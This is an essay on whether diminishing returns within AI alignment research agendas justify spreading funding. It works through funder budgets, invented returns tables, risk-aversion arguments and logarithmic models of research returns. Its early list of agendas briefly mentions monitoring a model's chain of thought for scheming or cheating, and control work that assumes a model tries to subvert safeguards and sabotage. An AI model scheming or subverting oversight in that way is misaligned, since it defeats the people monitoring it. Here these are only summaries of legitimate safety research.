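# Diminishing marginal returns within a research agenda as a reason to spread funding

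## Research agendas, budgets and the value of the next dollar

Diminishing marginal returns is the tendency of each extra unit of money or labour to add less than the unit before it. In research, for example, the tenth team to take up a line of work usually adds less than the first did. Suppose a funder has compared several research agendas in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and concluded that one of them, agenda A, is the best. There are two usual reasons to fund other agendas as well. The first is that returns within A fall as money goes in, so past some point the next dollar does more good elsewhere. The second is that spreading money reduces risk, since a funder who backs several agendas loses less if one of them turns out to be a dead end.

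### What counts as an agenda

A research agenda is a line of work with shared methods and a shared aim that someone can fund as a unit. It is bigger than a project and smaller than a field. The compilers of a yearly survey of technical AI safety sort its papers this way. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) they describe an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations, with similar methods, similar aims or a common circle of leaders and collaborators to give it unity. They ended up with about 70 of them. Four examples, following the descriptions in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), give the flavour:

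- Sparse coding, the home of sparse autoencoders: break a language model's internal activity into a few active components that people can interpret, then look among them for deception and other misbehaviour.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring: read the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer, and watch it for signs of scheming or cheating.
- Control: assume that a model is trying to subvert its safeguards, and design procedures that still get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.
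- RL safety: repair the ways in which reinforcement learning, or training by reward, teaches a system the wrong goal.

The borders between agendas are partly a matter of taste. Some agendas are coherent, such as the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic. Others are enormous and have no leader, such as "iterative alignment", the survey's label for the routine adjustment of models by optimising their output. The compilers split and merged agendas as they worked, let the same person or paper appear under several headings, and expect to redraw the scheme in later years. Any claim about falling returns therefore depends partly on how the agenda is defined. Work on sparse autoencoders may look crowded as an agenda of its own, but there seems to be plenty of room left if the agenda includes every method for studying a model's internals.

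### Who divides the money and the people

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment organisation named Resolution, was $160 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected 2026 giving of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million for Longview Philanthropy and $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though many of its figures are best guesses and some of the money appears in more than one row.

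A call for proposals shows more about how a funder divides money among agendas than yearly totals do. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five clusters, with roughly $40 million expected to be spent over five months. The foundation starred eight areas it was especially eager to fund and said it would set a high bar for three. In one unstarred area, the search for the concepts that a model represents internally, it asked applicants to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied approach. It also conceded that the list leaned toward areas its own evaluators knew, so the division reflected their familiarity as well as their judgement of where money would do the most.

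Governments contribute smaller sums. The British government runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants, in February 2026, went to 60 projects in eight countries. Each recipient can receive up to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The fund is much smaller than the Resolution grant and is divided among many more recipients.

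AI companies allocate staff more than grants, and one team leader's change of mind can shift as much effort as a large donation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems that bear more directly on safety. The yearly survey lists this work as a separate agenda, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that it occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full time. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

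A manager may shift people because their present work yields less than it did, or because other work has become more urgent, so neither move proves that the old agenda had run into falling returns. Lindsey's reasons include urgency, since Anthropic's newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which has made tools that inspect a model's internals more useful for monitoring.

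### Total, average and marginal value

We can reason about such choices using an agenda's returns curve, which plots the useful output we expect from the agenda against the resources that go into it. Writers on philanthropy also call this curve a returns function or, as in *Concave and convex altruism*, an impact function.

Nobody knows in advance what a piece of research will produce, so the height of the curve is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. If $10 million buys a 10 percent chance of a monitoring tool worth 1,000 units, and otherwise yields nothing, the expected value of that spending is 100 units. The units are arbitrary because alignment progress has no natural measure, but the comparisons below require only a common scale.

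Call the curve V(x), where x is the amount of resources. Three quantities follow from it:

- Total value is V(x), everything the agenda can be expected to yield with resources x.
- Average value is V(x)/x, the yield per dollar over all the dollars so far.
- Marginal value is the extra expected value from one more dollar, which is the slope of the curve at x, or V′(x).

An agenda has diminishing returns where the slope of its curve falls as x grows. The invented figures below show how much average and marginal returns can differ. Extra money raises agenda A's chance of success, but by less each time. Agenda B is less promising and has no funding yet. A success in either is worth 1,000 units, whatever happens in the other.

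| Agenda and money | Chance of success | Total value | Average value per $1M | Marginal value per $1M, over the last $10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, $10M | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| A, $20M | 15% | 150 | 7.5 | 5 |
| A, $30M | 17% | 170 | 5.7 | 2 |
| A, $40M | 17.5% | 175 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| B, $10M | 3% | 30 | 3 | 3 |

A has a higher average return than B at every level of funding in the table. Even at $40 million, A averages 4.4 units per million dollars against B's 3. But the fourth $10 million added only 5 units to A and would have added 30 to B. A funder with $40 million can therefore expect 200 units from giving $30 million to A and $10 million to B, compared with 175 from giving it all to A. Splitting the money is better even for a funder who is indifferent to risk.

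A can still be good research, and more money still helps it, since total value rises with each A row. The average value per dollar falls too, but it stays above the marginal value because it includes the highly productive first $10 million. A high average is therefore a poor guide to the value of the next grant.

The same point appears in general writing about charity, usually with simpler examples. *EA Concept* uses water, which has enormous average value because people die without it, though another gallon is worth almost nothing where water is plentiful. Diamonds are the reverse. Conceptually's *Marginal thinking* gives an example closer to the funder's problem, in which a charity may be the most effective in the world on average but, after a good round of fundraising, put extra donations into its weaker programmes. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* applies the point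 to whole areas of work. The area that deserves the most resources overall may not be the best place for the next unit if it already has a great deal.

Track records can mislead donors about the value of the next dollar because they describe dollars already spent. In August 2023, four of the part-time grantmakers to whom Manifund gives budgets granted $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that this one grant repaid the whole programme. That may be right, but this was the first money Timaeus ever had, and its results do not show what another $143,000 would add to an organisation that now holds a grant of $160 million. Manifund's own case for the programme is based on marginal returns. It contends that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The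 claim is plausible, though Manifund was raising money for the programme and picked its examples after seeing how they turned out.

Funders seldom publish a returns curve, but some publish a threshold, the lowest cost-effectiveness they will accept, which in principle estimates what their last dollar buys. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), two organisations lowered their thresholds in 2026 as giving grew. The charity evaluator GiveWell went from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, and Coefficient Giving from 2,000 to 1,000 times its own. The benchmarks differ, so these figures don't show which organisation does better, but the drops suggest that each expected its last dollar to buy less than before. This evidence is indirect for alignment, since GiveWell works mainly on global health, and a funder may also lower its threshold because it expects more money later.

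### Money per year and effort to date

It is still unclear whether the graph's horizontal axis measures the resources an agenda receives in a year or all the resources it has ever received. The two amounts can be very different. For example, by Manifund's figures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $64 million in 2026 and about $216 million in total since it began in 2019.

Suppose one research agenda has received $5 million a year for ten years and another $25 million a year for two. Each has had $50 million, but the second is spending five times as fast. Whether total or annual spending matters depends on why returns fall. Solved problems stay solved, so a shortage of easy problems depends on total spending so far. A shortage of experienced people to supervise newcomers depends much more on how many newcomers arrive this year.

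If an annual flow has grown by the same fraction g every year for a long time, the total to date, including this year, is this year's flow multiplied by (1 + g)/g. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety in 2025 and fits a growth rate of 21 percent a year. That gives a multiplier of about 5.8 and a total of roughly 3,500 person-years, about a sixth of them from 2025. The true total by this count of staff is probably lower, because the analysis assigns each organisation its present size from the year it was founded and so overstates the early years.

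Funding has grown faster. If Coefficient Giving reaches its target, it will have committed roughly $1.5 billion to this portfolio from 2024 through 2026, about two thirds of it in 2026 alone. An agenda can therefore have a very large budget despite a short history of spending.

Returns also depend on whether a charity expected the money. A contributor to *Returns functions and funding gaps*, a discussion among effective altruists, distinguishes the total a charity expects for the coming year from new money that arrives unexpectedly during the year. The contributor considers diminishing returns most likely for unexpected money but thinks an expected total could bring increasing returns, presumably because an organisation that knows its budget in advance can plan a larger project from the start.

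Coefficient Giving values resources received today more than resources that arrive in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. The terms of its grant to Resolution reflect the same constraint. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), $108 million is a base sum, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs.

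## Diminishing returns and risk aversion as separate reasons to spread money

A risk-neutral funder ranks options by expected value alone. A risk-averse funder accepts a lower expected value in exchange for less variation in the outcome. Both may fund several agendas, the first because returns diminish within each agenda and the second to reduce that variation.

The argument from diminishing returns goes like this:

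1. The funder wants the highest expected value it can get.
2. The marginal value of money in agenda A, the best one available, falls as A receives more.
3. Before the budget runs out, A's marginal value drops below what the first dollar would achieve in agenda B.
4. The funder should therefore give B some of the money.

The argument from risk aversion goes like this:

1. Nobody knows which agendas will succeed.
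2. A and B do not always succeed or fail together.
3. The funder will give up some expected value for a narrower range of outcomes.
4. Moving some money from A to B costs little enough expected value to be worth it.
5. The funder should therefore give B some of the money.

The argument from diminishing returns does not depend on uncertainty, and the argument from risk aversion works even if returns never fall. Suppose the funder is risk neutral and returns are linear, meaning that every dollar adds as much as the one before. If a dollar buys 1.2 units of expected value in A and 1.0 in B, each dollar moved from A to B loses 0.2 units, so the funder should give everything to A.

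### Landsburg's case for picking one charity

The economist Steven Landsburg thought most donors are in roughly this position. In his Slate column *Giving your all* (1997), he argued that a small donor who cares only about the recipients should choose one charity and stay with it. Someone who gives $100 to the aid organisation CARE has judged it the best use of that money. The gift barely reduces world hunger, so the same judgement should apply to the next $100.

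He backed this up with a thought experiment in which you have set aside $100 for CARE and $100 for the American Cancer Society, and then learn that a stranger is also sending CARE $100. You would probably still give to CARE. If the stranger's $100 does not make CARE a worse choice, it is hard to see why your own $100 should.

The mathematics is short. Let U(x, y, z) be the good done when three charities hold x, y and z dollars, and let the donor add Δx, Δy and Δz, which together come to a fixed sum C. For small gifts,

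U(x + Δx, y + Δy, z + Δz) ≈ U(x, y, z) + U₁Δx + U₂Δy + U₃Δz,

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the marginal values of a dollar to each charity. The right-hand side is largest when all of C goes to the charity with the highest marginal value. Uncertainty about what the charities will achieve doesn't change this, because it is already part of U. *The one charity theorem*, a short note with the same proof, extends the point to uncertainty about the marginal values themselves.

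The argument depends on the approximation, which treats the marginal values as constant over the size of the gift. Landsburg justified it by assuming that the gift is small relative to what the charities already have. *On charities and linear utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the approximation's accuracy depends on how much the gift changes a charity's effectiveness, and that the size of the charity's endowment is only a rough guide to this.

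In the post's example, charity X matches donations and is $50 short of its matching limit, while charity Y is normally 1.5 times as effective as X. If a dollar's ordinary effect at X is one unit, a donor with $100 gets 150 units by giving it all to Y. Giving it all to X also yields 150, because only the first $50 counts double. Giving $50 to each yields 175, regardless of the charities' endowments.

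A commenter on the post supplied a useful yardstick, which is to compare the fall in the best charity's effectiveness with its lead over the runner-up. Put in terms of agendas, if A already has a dollars and B has b, a risk-neutral funder should give the whole sum C to A as long as

V′_A(a + C) ≥ V′_B(b).

V′ is the slope of the returns curve. If A's slope falls by a steady amount k per dollar, the condition becomes C ≤ (V′_A(a) − V′_B(b))/k. A donor with $100 will nearly always satisfy it, but a foundation giving tens of millions to one agenda may not, particularly if B's slope starts close to A's.

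### Spreading when nothing is uncertain

Suppose a funder has 10 units of money to divide between two agendas, A and B, which both start with no money. Spending x units produces exactly 1.2√x units of value in A and 1.0√x in B.

If A gets x and B gets y, the slopes of their curves are 0.6/√x and 0.5/√y. The best division makes these slopes equal, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a little money from the agenda with the flatter curve to the other. That requires √x = 1.2√y, or x = 1.44y. With x + y = 10, A gets about 5.9 and B about 4.1.

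This division is worth 4.94, against 3.79 for putting everything into A. An even split yields 4.92, so the exact proportions matter much less than funding both agendas. A is the better agenda at every level of funding, but its tenth unit of money adds only 0.19, while the first unit in B adds 1.0. The example involves no risk, so risk aversion plays no part in this result.

### Spreading when returns never fall

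In the next example, returns are linear and an independent coin flip decides whether each agenda works. If A works, it yields 2.4 units of value per unit of money, and if B works, it yields 2.0. An agenda that fails yields nothing. The budget is again 10.

| Division | Neither works | Only B works | Only A works | Both work | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
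| Half to each | 0 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 11 |

Each column has a probability of one in four. A risk-neutral funder puts all the money into A. A funder who strongly wants to avoid ending up with nothing may prefer the even split, which lowers the chance of that outcome from 50 to 25 percent but also lowers the expected value by one unit.

An exact answer requires a rule for how much the funder dislikes risk. A common one is to maximise the expected square root of the total value, so that going from 0 to 10 counts for more than going from 10 to 20. A funder using this rule gives about 6.1 to A and 3.9 to B, and accepts an expected value of 11.2 instead of 12.

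The two funders therefore divide their money almost identically, 5.9 to 4.1 and 6.1 to 3.9, but for unrelated reasons. The square root describes how money turns into research in the first example and how the funder feels about the result in the coin-flip example. An outsider could not infer a funder's reason from the grants alone.

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two reasons in a similar way. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), she considers a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which does either one or two units of good per $100, however much it receives. A donor who maximises expected value has no reason to split the money here. To give such a donor a reason, Buchak has to change the set-up so that the good done per dollar falls as a charity receives more, each dollar raises the chance of success by less than the last, or gifts to one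 charity affect what the other can do.

A donor who gives extra weight to bad outcomes does prefer to split, unless the charities always succeed or fail together. Suppose each charity has an even, independent chance of being the more effective kind. Every division then has an expected value of 3 units. Buchak's rule counts the guaranteed 2 units in full but discounts the chance of getting more. Suppose we discount by squaring the probabilities, which fits the numbers in one of Buchak's illustrations. Giving everything to one charity has a 50 percent chance of two extra units, so it scores 2 + 2 × 0.5² = 2.5. Splitting has a 75 percent chance of at least one extra unit and a 25 percent chance of two, so it scores 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625.

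### Three tests

We can tell the arguments apart by changing the situation and checking whether the case for spreading survives.

| Change | Diminishing returns | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome is certain | Survives | Fails |
| The agendas succeed or fail together | Survives | Fails |
| The budget is tiny beside what the agendas already have | Fails | Usually fails, but depends on which risk the funder dislikes |

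"Certain" has to mean that each agenda reliably delivers its present expected value at every level of funding, not that the funder finds out which agenda will work, since then even a risk-neutral funder would change its plans. The distinction matters because returns can diminish through probabilities alone. In the previous section's table of invented figures, each extra $10 million raised agenda A's chance of success by less than the last. If we replace those gambles with their expected values, returns still diminish and the case for spreading money still holds.

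In the correlation test, a single coin flip decides whether both agendas succeed or both fail. In the linear example, B now succeeds only when A does, and produces less value, so it offers no protection and the risk-averse funder returns to A. In the square-root example, adding the same coin flip and doubling the value of success to keep expected values the same leaves the 5.9 to 4.1 split unchanged. This assumes that the total value is the sum of the two agendas' values. If they pursue the same goal and one success is enough, correlation also matters to a risk-neutral funder, which is a third reason to spread money.

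The budget test is harder to apply here because square-root curves are infinitely steep at zero. If neither agenda has any money, even a single dollar should be divided 59 to 41, but that result is an artifact of the formula. Suppose instead that A and B already have 10 units each. A's slope is then 0.19 and B's is 0.16, and A's slope stays higher until A has received another 4.4 units. A funder with less than that should give it all to A, as Landsburg recommended, and should divide only a larger budget.

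Ordinary risk aversion fades in the same way. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) recall in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt proved in the 1960s and 1970s that someone with a smoothly curved utility function will accept any favourable gamble if it is small enough. This is because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. If other people's work has already secured 100 units of value in the coin-flip example, the funder who maximises the expected square root of the total now puts all 10 into A.

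The exception is a funder who cares about the good its own money does, rather than the total. That funder always starts from zero, whatever others have achieved, so it may want to split even $100. *On not diversifying charity* describes this as the difference between caring how many lives you save and caring how many people die.

It is also not obvious whether to consider each donor's budget or the combined budget of all donors. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes donors who each pick the best charity and still spread out as a group, because the first ones fill its room for more funding and later ones move on to the next. This works if donors can see what others have given. If many of them decide at once by the same reasoning, they can give the same charity more than it has room for. In *Dialogue on donation splitting*, one participant argues that such donors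 should each split, since together they act as one large donor. The other is reluctant to recommend something that helps only if everybody does it. Both are talking about diminishing returns, even though each gift is small.

### Why people confuse them

Some of the confusion arises because economists usually explain risk aversion as a kind of diminishing returns. A second million dollars improves most people's lives less than the first, so they refuse an even bet between losing everything and doubling their money. Similarly, a funder can be neutral about risks to the amount of good done and still be cautious with money, because the last million in a large budget does less good than the first.

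Tomasik (2013) imagines two altruists choosing startups to join. Each startup has a 3 percent chance of paying each altruist there $10 million, and money beyond the first $10 million does much less good. If both join the same startup, they have a 3 percent chance of $20 million. If they join different ones, they have nearly a 6 percent chance of at least $10 million. The expected amount of money is the same, but the expected good is higher if they separate. The reason to separate is diminishing returns, although it looks like hedging and Tomasik describes it as not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

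Logarithms make the resemblance even closer. The Kelly criterion is a rule for gamblers and investors who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over many rounds. Each round multiplies wealth by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose exactly one of two horses will win, the first with probability p, and the bettor stakes everything, a share f on the first horse and the rest on the second. Whatever the odds, the bettor should choose f to maximise

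p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

and the answer is f = p. A horse with a 60 percent chance gets 60 percent of the money.

Another funder might support agendas with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of an agenda's money adds the same amount of value. If spending x on A returns 0.6 log x and spending y on B returns 0.4 log y, the best division of the budget is also 60 to 40. The algebra is the same, but 0.6 now measures how productive A is rather than its chance of winning.

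Only one of the two terms will come true for the gambler, and a gambler who knew which horse would win would bet everything on it. The funder collects both terms with certainty and still divides the budget 60 to 40. The two also have different reasons for using a logarithm. The gambler uses one because winnings are reinvested, but a research grant does not return winnings for the funder to stake again. The funder's logarithm is an empirical claim about how quickly research gets harder, and it may be false.

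The Kelly rule applies to a charitable endowment before anyone spends it, which is how Christiano (2013) used it in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*. Christiano thought that investors who support a rare cause should follow something like the rule, while those who support a popular cause should worry less about their own portfolios and more about the combined portfolio of everyone who will give to it.

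People also spread donations for reasons that neither argument covers. In an experiment by Null with 200 real donors, most split their gifts among several international development charities with similar missions, even when some offered better matching rates. They gave up matching funds worth 25 percent of their gifts. Null attributed about two thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest to risk aversion. A divided budget therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a belief in diminishing returns.

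### Whether altruists should be risk neutral

A common objection to spreading money is that altruists should be close to risk neutral. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours making this argument. Ten times as much money won't make you ten times happier, so it makes sense to be careful with your own income. But helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one, so someone trying to do good can take bigger risks. If that is right, splitting donations between charities to reduce risk wastes money.

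This is a serious objection to the argument from risk aversion, but it has no force against the argument from diminishing returns, which already assumes risk neutrality. Even if saving ten lives is exactly ten times as good as saving one, ten times the money may save fewer than ten times as many lives.

Tomasik accepts the reply for large charities that can easily expand, but recommends the opposite for small new ones. A new project may depend on seed money to exist, its first employees are often much better than later ones, and if it researches important questions, it may run out of the most important ones. Tomasik also guesses that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million, rather than the 1,000 times that linear returns would imply, because good recipients are hard to find. This is only one person's guess about their own giving, but it shows how someone can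 be nearly risk neutral about doing good and far from risk neutral about money.

Christiano argued that even small donors have reason to limit financial risk, because donors' fortunes rise and fall together. Otherwise, a donor whose savings are minute beside the world's philanthropy could treat returns as linear and take any risk that pays on average. But if the stock market crashes, other donors lose money too, and each remaining dollar does more good. *Against much financial risk tolerance* makes the same argument. Tomasik's example is a charity that does 1 unit of good per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 after that. A small donor's dollar does 0.9 units of good if the charity has $110 million, but 1 unit if a crash leaves it with $90 million. The value of even a small donor's dollar therefore depends on the returns curve of the whole cause. Christiano still favoured fairly risky investments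 because he thought returns to most causes fall more slowly than a logarithm implies.

Buchak holds that funders can rationally be averse to risk in the amount of good they do. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that we may act on our own dislike of risk when only we are affected, but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. Snowden's earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason …* (2015), allowed one exception, for donors who might lose the motivation to give after a run of failures.

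A more damaging criticism concerns funders who dislike risk in their own results. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor with $1,000 and two health charities, each with a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money might cut the chance of achieving nothing to 25 percent. They argue that this reduction appeals only to someone who wants to have made a difference personally, and that the preference can make the world worse.

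In one example, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but also does a little harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. Donors who are sufficiently averse to risk in their own results both choose safe projects, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky projects, they would have been certain to save four lives and would have done no harm. Research funders can make the same mistake if each insists on a balanced portfolio when the field as a whole is already balanced.

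This criticism doesn't apply to aversion to risk in the total good, but such aversion gives small funders little reason to spread their money. The world's future is already so uncertain that adding a modest gamble barely changes the range of outcomes. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) showed that with enough background uncertainty of the right kind, the option with the higher expected value is at least as likely to reach any given level of total good, and more likely to reach some levels. Anyone who prefers more good to less should then choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. Mu and colleagues calculated that someone whose wealth already varies with a standard deviation of more than $200, with a suitable chance of large losses, should accept an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11.

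Buchak accepts the point but notes that it weakens as the sums grow, because an amount as large as everyone's donations combined can outweigh the background. A risk-averse funder of that size would still have reason to spread its money. Snowden, who rejects risk aversion on behalf of others, also finds the reasons for giving to several charities most persuasive for large grant-making institutions rather than individual donors.

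## Logarithmic and other models of research returns

How widely a risk-neutral funder should spread money depends on how fast returns fall. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* quotes Open Philanthropy as saying that it tends to think of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and adds that the reason may be mostly convenience. Open Philanthropy said it based this on a model by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who derived logarithmic returns in two ways, one for a single problem and one for a whole field.

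### One problem of unknown difficulty

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt considers problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Examples are building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. By contrast, giving every child a laptop is hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well.

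In this model, each problem has a fixed difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem. If we knew D, the returns curve would be a single step. Because we don't, the expected returns curve is smooth, and its shape depends on which values of D we consider likely.

Cotton-Barratt proposes treating every order of magnitude within some range as equally likely, so D is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. The justification is that someone who is unsure even of D's order of magnitude should have a wide, smooth probability curve on a logarithmic scale, and such a curve is roughly flat over any short stretch.

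Call the lowest plausible difficulty L and the highest U. The logarithm of D is equally likely to fall anywhere between ln L and ln U, so the chance of success by the time spending reaches x is the share of that interval below ln x:

P(x) = ln(x/L) / ln(U/L).

Doubling x adds ln 2 / ln(U/L) to this chance, whatever x was. If a solution is worth B, the expected value is B × P(x), and its slope gives the marginal value:

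V′(x) = B / (x ln(U/L)).

Suppose L is $1 million and U is $1 billion. Each doubling of spending then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The next million adds about 1.4 points when spending has reached $10 million, but only 0.14 points when it has reached $100 million.

Returns fall here even though the problem's difficulty, D, stays the same, because each extra million covers a smaller part of the range of difficulties we thought possible.

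These are the chances as they look before work starts. A funder who has spent x without success has learned that D is greater than x, which rules out the easy cases and raises the chance that the next dollar will be the one that succeeds. That chance becomes

1 / (x ln(U/x)).

In the example, the next million dollars now has a 2.2 percent chance of success after $10 million of spending and a 0.43 percent chance after $100 million. The chance still falls until spending reaches U/e, or $368 million, then rises to about 1 percent per million at $900 million.

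A funder shouldn't take that rise as a reason to persist. The rise occurs because the model guarantees a solution by $1 billion, so repeated failure means success must be close. If we allow at least a 13 percent chance that $1 billion won't be enough, the chance of success per million dollars falls throughout.

Cotton-Barratt compares this with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and suits cases where we have no idea of the problem's scale. After x has been spent without success, the chance that another unit will succeed is α/x, where α describes how thin the tail is. Both versions contain the factor 1/x, so choosing between them doesn't change the general pattern much.

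Both also treat failure as evidence about difficulty alone, though a researcher can fail at an easy problem because the idea was bad. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu models someone who can't tell a hard problem from a bad idea and finds that the best search alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. An agenda is usually one approach to a problem, so its failures may be weak evidence about what a different agenda could achieve on the same problem.

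### Scale, neglect and tractability

A later essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), gives the marginal value of research as kB/x, where B is the scale of the problem, 1/x is its neglectedness, and k is its tractability. These three factors correspond to a checklist that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were already using to compare causes. If p is the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches U, then k is p / ln(U/x).

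Because difficulty enters only through a logarithm, a bad guess about it does limited damage. Cotton-Barratt illustrates the method with nuclear fusion, using rough figures. The world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Another dollar brings the solution slightly closer in time, and the expected benefit is

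(0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22.

If the even chance came only after spending had grown ten-thousandfold, the estimate would be $11. A hundredfold error in the difficulty therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two, while the same error in the benefit would change it by a factor of 100.

The logarithmic model is convenient for comparing agendas, since nobody knows how hard alignment problems are. But it makes the estimates depend heavily on 1/x, where x is the funding an agenda has already received. If two agendas have equal scale and tractability, and one has received $10 million and the other $100,000, the formula makes the next dollar a hundred times as valuable in the smaller one. This result depends on the assumption that returns are still logarithmic at $100,000.

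### A field of many problems

The one-problem model describes expected returns, but actual returns are zero until the problem is solved and then jump all at once. Many agendas instead produce a series of partial results. For these, Cotton-Barratt gives a separate argument that actual as well as expected returns are approximately logarithmic.

The argument needs three assumptions about the problems in a field:

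- Their difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are not systematically worth more or less than easier ones.
- No single solution is worth far more than all the others.

An invented example shows why returns can be logarithmic. A field has ten problems that cost 1 unit each to solve, ten that cost 10 and ten that cost 100, and each solution is worth 1. If researchers start with the easiest problems, the first ten solutions cost 10 units in total, the next ten cost 100 and the last ten cost 1,000. Each batch adds the same value but costs ten times as much as the one before.

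Researchers don't always start with the easiest problems, so Cotton-Barratt considers three cases. With complete knowledge, they would work through the problems in order of benefit per unit of resources, highest first. If they knew only the difficulties, they would go from easiest to hardest. If they knew nothing, they would divide their resources equally among all the problems at once. Real fields fall somewhere between complete knowledge and none, and all three cases give roughly logarithmic returns over the middle of a field's life.

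Cotton-Barratt tests this with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest costs 1 unit and each one after that costs 5% more than the last, so the hardest costs about 125. Together they cost about 2,610 units (Cotton-Barratt's total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem). If returns were exactly logarithmic, marginal value after 1,000 units of spending would be a fifth of its level after 200.

When researchers work on all the problems in parallel, they have solved 16 after 200 units and 58 after 1,000, and marginal value has fallen to about a quarter. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under a logarithmic model.

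Marginal value falls more slowly because each solved problem frees resources for those that remain. By the end, the whole budget goes to a few problems. The effect is weaker if the problems vary more in difficulty. With 200 problems, each again 5 percent harder than the last, marginal value falls by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the logarithmic prediction.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that the distortion matters much in practice, because work in most fields raises more questions than it answers. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, as a possible exception.

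The easiest-first order gives an exact formula. The first n problems cost 20 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) units in total, so after spending x the number solved is

n = ln(1 + x/20) / ln 1.05.

Marginal value after 1,000 units is then 220/1,020, or about 22 percent, of its level after 200 units. The 1 inside the logarithm makes this slightly more than a fifth, and its effect is much larger when an agenda is new.

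### Rescher's law and the historical record

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns in science in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* presents the law, knowledge grows as the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information brings only linear growth in knowledge.

According to a review of a later Rescher book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the significance of new information depends on its size relative to what we already have, so the thousandth page on a subject adds less than the tenth. If each small addition dI is worth dI/I, the total value grows as the logarithm of I. This reasoning doesn't involve a distinction between easy and hard problems.

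The reviewer also reports that doubling knowledge takes four times the information. That would be true if knowledge grew with the square root of information, but if it grows with the logarithm, doubling knowledge requires squaring the amount of information.

Rescher's law applies to research budgets only if information grows in proportion to spending. The law also needs a measure of knowledge, and the reviewer is unconvinced by Rescher's measures. One of these is how often other work cites an item, but authors may cite something repeatedly because they think it is wrong.

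In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The law held in both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square-root relationship fitted better. The relationship fluctuated a great deal. But when Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or increasing.

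Whether returns appear to diminish can therefore depend on which output is measured. An alignment agenda could keep producing papers at a constant rate per dollar while its important findings became much rarer.

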